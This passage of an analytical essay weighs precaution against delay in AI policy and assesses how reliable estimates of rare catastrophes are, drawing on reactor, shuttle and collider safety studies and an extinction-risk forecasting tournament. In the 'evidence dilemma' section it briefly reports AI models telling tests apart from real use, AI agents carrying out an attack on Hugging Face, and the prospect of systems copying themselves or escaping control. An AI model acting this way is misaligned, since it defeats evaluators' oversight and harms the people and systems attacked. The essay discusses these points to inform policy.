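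The case for waiting is stronger when the alternative is a single huge project than when it is a gradual programme. It is not a case against research, because waiting is worthwhile only if we learn something in the meantime. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe another result from Freeman's team, that better estimates of future temperatures help people choose the right sea walls whether the news is good or bad, even if nobody cuts emissions.

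### When the benefits are uncertain too

The climate result relies on knowing that cutting carbon dioxide emissions lowers the eventual temperature, whatever the climate sensitivity is, and on few people expecting large benefits from several degrees of warming. With AI, people are unsure about the benefits, the harms and the effects of restrictions.

Suppose an AI system's power is uncertain, with an average of 3 on some scale. Its harm equals the square of its power, and its benefit equals 1.2 times that square. If the standard deviation of its power is 1, the expected harm is 10 and the expected benefit is 12. If the standard deviation is 1.5, they are 11.25 and 13.5. Greater uncertainty raises the expected harm, as Lewandowsky's result implies, but it also raises the expected net benefit from 2 to 2.25. If the harm had the larger multiplier, greater uncertainty would make the balance worse.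 We therefore can't tell from the shape of the damage curve alone whether uncertainty about AI favours restraint.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes other than climate change, and thought each might deserve its own rough estimate. The gap Nordhaus found in Weitzman's theorem for the climate also exists for AI, because an immense expected loss justifies restrictions only if they reduce the chance of that loss. A ban that moved development to less careful companies could increase that chance, and the possible loss would then count just as heavily against the ban.

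Irreversibility is a better guide here. If governments delay a useful AI system by two years, most of its benefits can still arrive two years late, but nobody can correct a mistake that causes extinction. This difference favours caution even for someone who expects AI to do more good than harm, as long as the delay brings useful knowledge. But some losses from delay are also permanent. Patients may die before a better treatment arrives, or a disaster that AI could have prevented may strike. Rivals may also use the time to get ahead, which was Cowen's reason for saying that nobody can stand still.

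The same reasoning applies to the form of a restriction. A legislature can repeal a law, but the agencies and firms that benefit from it may resist. A government that wants to keep its options open would choose specific restrictions that expire soon, and would be most careful about steps that nobody can reverse, such as releasing open models.

### The evidence dilemma

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change faster than evidence about their risks arrives. A government that acts early may impose rules that prove useless or harmful, but if it waits for firm evidence, the harm may already have happened. The experts do not say which mistake governments should prefer.

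In the terms of the flood barrier example, they are asking whether $q$ is large enough compared with $x$. Both are hard to estimate for AI. Researchers can learn quickly, because they can run thousands of tests on a system in a day. But Bengio and his co-authors also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less informative. OpenAI did not trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until a week after it ended. Governments could learn a lot about job losses or fraud from a few years of monitoring, while most of the harm was still preventable. But with a system that might escape control permanently, all of the harm could result from a single delay.

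Researchers disagree about how much evidence a government should require before it acts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a very high standard leads officials to systematically neglect some risks. Evidence is easiest to gather for harms that have happened before and are simple to measure, and AI companies control much of the information about their own systems. The paper compares demands for more evidence with the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies.

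The comparison with tobacco is only partly fair. By the mid-1960s, doctors had strong statistical evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the industry was denying it. No comparable evidence exists for extinction by AI, so someone who asks for more evidence may be right that there is little. The point about who holds the information is much stronger, because an official can learn almost nothing from an absence of reported accidents if companies don't have to report them.

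Casper and his co-authors conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence. They propose 15 goals for governments, including registers of advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports of incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025), including Narayanan, defend the phrase "evidence-based", which the other group distrusts, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*. They argue that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. They favour testing before release, more openness from companies, monitoring of harms afterwards and legal protection for outside researchers. They also warn against using incomplete evidence as an excuse for doing nothing. The other group recommends similar measures, so the two disagree less about what to do now than their papers'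 titles suggest.

Reporting rules increase the chance of learning in time, but they do little to slow the harm. A government that adopts them still has to decide what to do if the evidence remains ambiguous while AI systems become more capable. In 2024 Bommasani and several of the same colleagues suggested agreeing beforehand which findings would lead to which policies. Which findings someone chooses depends on how they expect a disaster to begin. Someone who expects serious but survivable accidents first can wait for demonstrated harm before imposing restrictions. Someone who thinks the first clear sign might be the catastrophe itself has to choose an earlier trigger, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, and accept that some restrictions will prove unnecessary.

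## How reliable are estimates of rare disasters?

A government that sets its triggers in advance has to judge how probable each kind of disaster is. Published estimates usually exist, and in a few cases enough time has passed to compare them with what happened.

### Reactors and rockets

In 1975 the engineer Norman Rasmussen and his team completed the Reactor Safety Study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex machine. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a pump that doesn't start, and works back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Analysts multiply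 the probabilities along each path, then add the results for the paths that end in disaster.

Rasmussen's team concluded that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. American reactors of the kind they studied have now run for roughly 5,000 years in total, with one core melt, at Three Mile Island in 1979. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one core melt by now was about 22 per cent, so the American record hardly contradicts it. Worldwide, large power reactors have run for about 20,000 years in total, and three accidents have melted cores, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At Rasmussen's rate we would expect one, and the chance of three or more is about 8 per cent. Chernobyl had a very different design, so the comparison is a little unfair. The estimate was probably too low by a factor of a few, which is fairly accurate for a first attempt.

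Such calculations are usually weakest where several safeguards can fail for the same reason. Suppose a pipe in a reactor bursts once in 1,000 years, and each of two pumps has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the pumps fail independently, the reactor loses its cooling once in 10 million years. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single cause disables both, it loses its cooling about once in 900,000 years. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down within days.

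A review group told the Commission in 1978 that it could not say whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, but that he had greatly understated their margins of error. His team had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes were more dangerous than the large pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve and a misreading by the operators. So the study identified the sources of danger more reliably than it estimated their probabilities.

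Estimates of the chance of losing a NASA space shuttle and its crew differed by a factor of about 1,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986, wrote in his appendix to its report that they ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

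NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing at least two was about 39 per cent by the engineers' estimate of the risk, and about one in a million by the managers'. The engineers' estimate was also consistent with the record of earlier rockets. Feynman cited a count of nearly 2,900 flights, of which 121 had failed, and thought great care might bring the failure rate just below 1 in 100.

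*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the shuttle with the risk from AI and points out that the shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. It treats the difference between the two cases as one of degree, which is right, but the degree matters because the engineers could count failed rockets and had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, whereas nobody has a count of civilisations that built superintelligent AI. The shuttle is better evidence for the narrower point that managers with a launch schedule to keep can believe a risk estimate a thousand times too low.

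### When the argument is wrong

Anyone who reads that a disaster has a one in a billion chance is relying on an argument, and the people who made it may have slipped. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when the figure is very small. A scientific report supplies only $r$, the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. If the argument has a probability $f$ of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is $q$ when it is, the overall risk is

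$$R=(1-f)\,r+f\,q.$$

Suppose $r$ is one in a billion, while $f$ and $q$ are each 1 in 1,000. Then

$$R=0.999\times 10^{-9}+10^{-3}\times 10^{-3}\approx 1.001\times 10^{-6},$$

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the scientists refined their calculation and lowered their figure to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

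A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, even though mistakes can be fatal.

An estimate can be wrong because of a flaw in the theory, the model or the calculation. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay warms the rock. In 1954 American physicists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another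 expected metric ones.

When the published probability of a disaster is one in a billion, almost any other figure is larger, so doubt about the figure pushes the estimate up. Doubt about an argument that disaster is nearly certain pushes the estimate down in the same way. For middling probabilities, such as 10 per cent, a small chance of error makes the estimate more uncertain but changes it little in either direction.

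Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be wrong. Even with a 90 per cent chance that readers should take such reports at face value, the average probability in the example would still be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the published figure.

The weak point of the method is the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which is the second 1 in 1,000 in the example. That figure has to come from judgement or other evidence. If an engineer finds an error in a proof that a bridge will stand, her estimate of the chance that it will fall should return to what it would have been without the proof. The formula shows that a tiny published figure can't establish how likely a disaster is, but it doesn't give the true probability.

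### The collider

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva smashes protons together at close to the speed of light. Before it started in 2008, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The main reassurance came from cosmic rays. These particles from space have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying them.

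Physicists had used this reasoning for an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, and put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion for each year of operation. According to Ord and colleagues, their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far above the physicists' estimate of the risk.

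In 2005, when that machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so they would find their own world intact even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion a year. The case supports Ord and colleagues, since experts had missed a flaw in an important safety argument. But the repaired argument gave an even lower risk, so a flaw in a reassuring argument does not necessarily mean that the danger is real.

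For the new collider, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano built a case with several layers:

1. Any tiny black hole should evaporate at once, according to several different physical theories.
2. If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made similar black holes that lodged in the Earth long ago, with no visible harm.
3. If black holes were stable, neutral and fast-growing, cosmic rays would have created them inside dense stars and destroyed those stars within a short time. Astronomers can see that such stars are old.

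Layers like these are the best defence against a hidden error, provided they do not all contain the same one. If each layer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the failures are independent, all three will fail one time in a billion. But if a mistake common to every layer, such as a misunderstanding of gravity, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing them all to fail, the chance of total failure rises to about 1 in 10,000.

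Ord and colleagues thought this was still not enough. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overconfident to assume a figure that low without further argument, and asked for a wider review that included people from outside physics.

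*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. A calculation can produce such a number, but nobody can be that sure the calculation is correct. The physicists' better reply to Ord and colleagues is that the long history of cosmic rays would be reassuring even if much of the detailed theory failed. This suggests that the chance of disaster given a flaw was also very low. Asking for a second opinion was still sensible, because a review takes little effort compared with the stakes.

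The collider has since run for years without harm. This is almost no evidence about who was right, because the collider would very probably have caused no harm even if the risk had been one in a million.

### The tournament

AI risk has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence, and most published estimates come from asking people. The most careful exercise of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters, people with a track record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then compared reasons and revised their estimates in teams.

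The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. A correct prediction of extinction can't be rewarded afterwards, so on the long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. The idea is that people who think hard about a question will get closer to the truth, so the truth is the best guess about what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works when there is so little evidence. They add that in any later tournament the published medians would be an obvious answer to copy.

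The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the median AI expert. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 12 per cent or more. A quarter of the superforecasters gave at least 1 per cent, and the lowest quarter gave close to zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that several participants, most of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero on some extinction questions.

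Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side moved the other much in four months of argument, despite rewards for persuasion. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their view when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

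The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42 per cent of them had attended effective altruist meetings, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. This could have raised the experts' median estimate, although people may attend such meetings because they have studied the danger.

The way someone asks the question can matter even more than whom they ask. The blogger titotal cites the institute's surveys of the public in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. When the institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 2 per cent. In a follow-up, it first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

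If people had a settled belief, the format would not change their answers that much. Percentages may push answers up, since few people think of writing 0.0001 per cent, and the lightning example may push them down. The survey can't show which answer is closer to the truth, and trained forecasters may be less easily swayed. But the result is a good reason to distrust any poll in which people with no practice at very small numbers give a percentage for extinction.

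### What has happened since

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
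| Score on MMLU, an exam across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. But they did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.6 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical forecaster in either group did no better than a simple rule of assuming that nothing would change. That rule does well partly because most rare events don't happen in any given three years, so its good score is not a reason to worry less about them.

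Experts have continued to underestimate AI. In a later survey, the median expert expected the best system to solve 14 per cent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But some forecasts for 2025 were too high, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

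Forecasters who underestimated the pace of AI progress may also have underestimated the risk of extinction, but by how much depends on why their estimate was low. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38 per cent by giving a 10 per cent chance that anyone builds superhuman AI by 2100 and a 3.8 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone. If fast progress persuades her that such AI is certain, her estimate rises to 3.8 per cent, above the experts' median. But if she began with 76 per cent and 0.5 per cent, her estimate rises only to 0.5 per cent.

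Fast progress on tests is evidence about whether such AI will arrive, but scores on a mathematics test provide little evidence about what would happen afterwards. Speed might also matter because it leaves less time to prepare.

The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of any of the long-term risks, including extinction. An official therefore can't find the right estimate of extinction risk by looking for the best short-range forecasters. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* notes, from a review of the literature, that there is no good evidence about long-range skill to use instead.

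### A hundred million forecasts

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long record of forecasts could not show how reliable estimates of rare disasters are. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second, out of caution, never reports a probability below 1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for the first to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring better than the second.

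The two differ only on events with a true chance below 1 per cent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, that is one event in a hundred, and even then the cautious forecaster loses very little. Write $\varepsilon$ for the 1 per cent floor. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, the average gap per event is about

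$$\varepsilon\times\frac{\varepsilon}{4}=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}=0.000025.$$

Under the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, the gap is about $\varepsilon^3/3$, or 0.0000003. Luck changes the score on a single event by many thousands of times that amount. The number of forecasts needed to average out luck grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$ for the logarithmic score and $1/\varepsilon^6$ for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor get their figures of about a hundred million and a trillion from these expressions. They leave out constant factors, and a fuller calculation gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion.

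The calculation is sound, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the two forecasters judge different events. Most of the difference in their scores then comes from luck in which questions each one gets. If they judge the same events, their scores differ only on the rare ones, and nearly all of the luck cancels out. The same example then requires only about 100,000 forecasts under either score. Since the forecasters score the same on 99 in every 100 of those questions, an organiser who asked only about events with a chance below 1 per cent would need about 1,000.

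Large overestimates are even easier to detect. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 1 per cent to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If the forecasts were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 5 per cent ($0.99^{300}$). So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call a habit of overestimating rare events empirically undetectable.

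The conclusion about extinction still holds in a weaker form. Testing how well someone judges rare events requires hundreds of possible events whose outcomes will be known soon, and someone who is good at judging dam failures may be bad at judging AI. Testing also gets harder as the probabilities shrink. Showing that a kind of event has a chance below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases in which it doesn't happen.

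### Risk models for AI

Some researchers hope to replace guesses about AI with something closer to Rasmussen's method. Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts to discuss how to do this, focusing on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some ways of losing control of AI. An analyst can list a reactor's pipes and valves, but a general-purpose AI system can fail, or help an attacker, in ways that nobody thought to list. The participants therefore suspected that many current risk models give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a company compare safeguards, but it cannot justify declaring a system safe.

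Models that break a disaster into steps can also mislead when the steps are connected. Titotal gives the example of Nate Silver, an election forecaster who in 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2 per cent. Silver counted six hurdles and gave Trump an even chance at each, which comes to 1.6 per cent. But a candidate who clears one hurdle has shown strength that will help him at the next. If clearing the first hurdle had raised Trump's chance at each of the other five to 80 per cent, his overall chance would have been 16 per cent.

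The steps in AI risk models are connected too, because a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Most current models nevertheless treat the steps as independent. Modelling the connections properly takes a lot of work, since ten uncertain quantities form 45 pairs. Several participants doubted that the extra detail was worth adding when the data are so poor, and thought it more realistic to aim for an estimate to the nearest factor of ten.

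The hardest part of estimating the risk of a rare disaster is checking the estimate. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but a model of catastrophic risk from AI could be tested this way only after a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing single steps of the model instead. For example, a trial can measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and modellers can compare the result with their assumptions. Without such evidence, they have to ask experts, and some have begun to use language models as simulated experts. This method is cheap but partly circular, because it relies on AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems.

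The participants largely agreed that the field needs several models. If two models disagree, comparing them shows which assumption matters most. If they disagree about the total damage but rank the safeguards in the same order, an official can still choose a safeguard. As with the layers of the collider's safety case, though, agreement between models is weaker evidence if the modellers all consulted the same experts.

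### Using an unreliable number

Titotal thinks estimates of extinction risk are so uncertain that they confuse people more than they inform them. This is a fair criticism of any single estimate. But it would be a mistake to ignore the risk, because that has the same effect as setting it at zero, and nothing in the record of the forecasts supports zero. An unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high, and NASA's managers found that theirs was too low.

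Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each end. Suppose 99 forecasters put a risk at 0.1 per cent and one puts it at 50 per cent. The median is 0.1 per cent and the average is about 0.6 per cent. Anyone can raise the average by naming a large enough number, but using the median means disregarding the lone forecaster, who may know something. The choice between them has to depend on the forecasters' reasons.

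Ord's formula also applies here. Suppose an official accepts the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent but sees a one in ten chance that their reasoning is badly wrong and the experts' 3 per cent is right. Her estimate is then about 0.64 per cent. If she instead accepts the experts' figure but sees a one in ten chance that the superforecasters are right, her estimate is about 2.7 per cent. The same doubt raises the low figure by about 70 per cent but lowers the high one by less than 10 per cent.

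The importance of the remaining disagreement depends on the cost of the measure she is considering. In the earlier example, a $10 billion measure against a $50 trillion loss had to lower the danger by 0.02 percentage points. That is 1/150 of the danger if the experts are right, and about 1/19 if the superforecasters are right. A good measure might well achieve both reductions, in which case she doesn't need to decide which group is right. A restriction that costs $1 trillion has to lower the danger by 2 percentage points. It would have to remove two-thirds of the danger if the experts are right, and could not pay for itself if the superforecasters are right. The unreliability of the estimates is a serious obstacle to a decision of that size, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to ask for better evidence than a survey of opinion.
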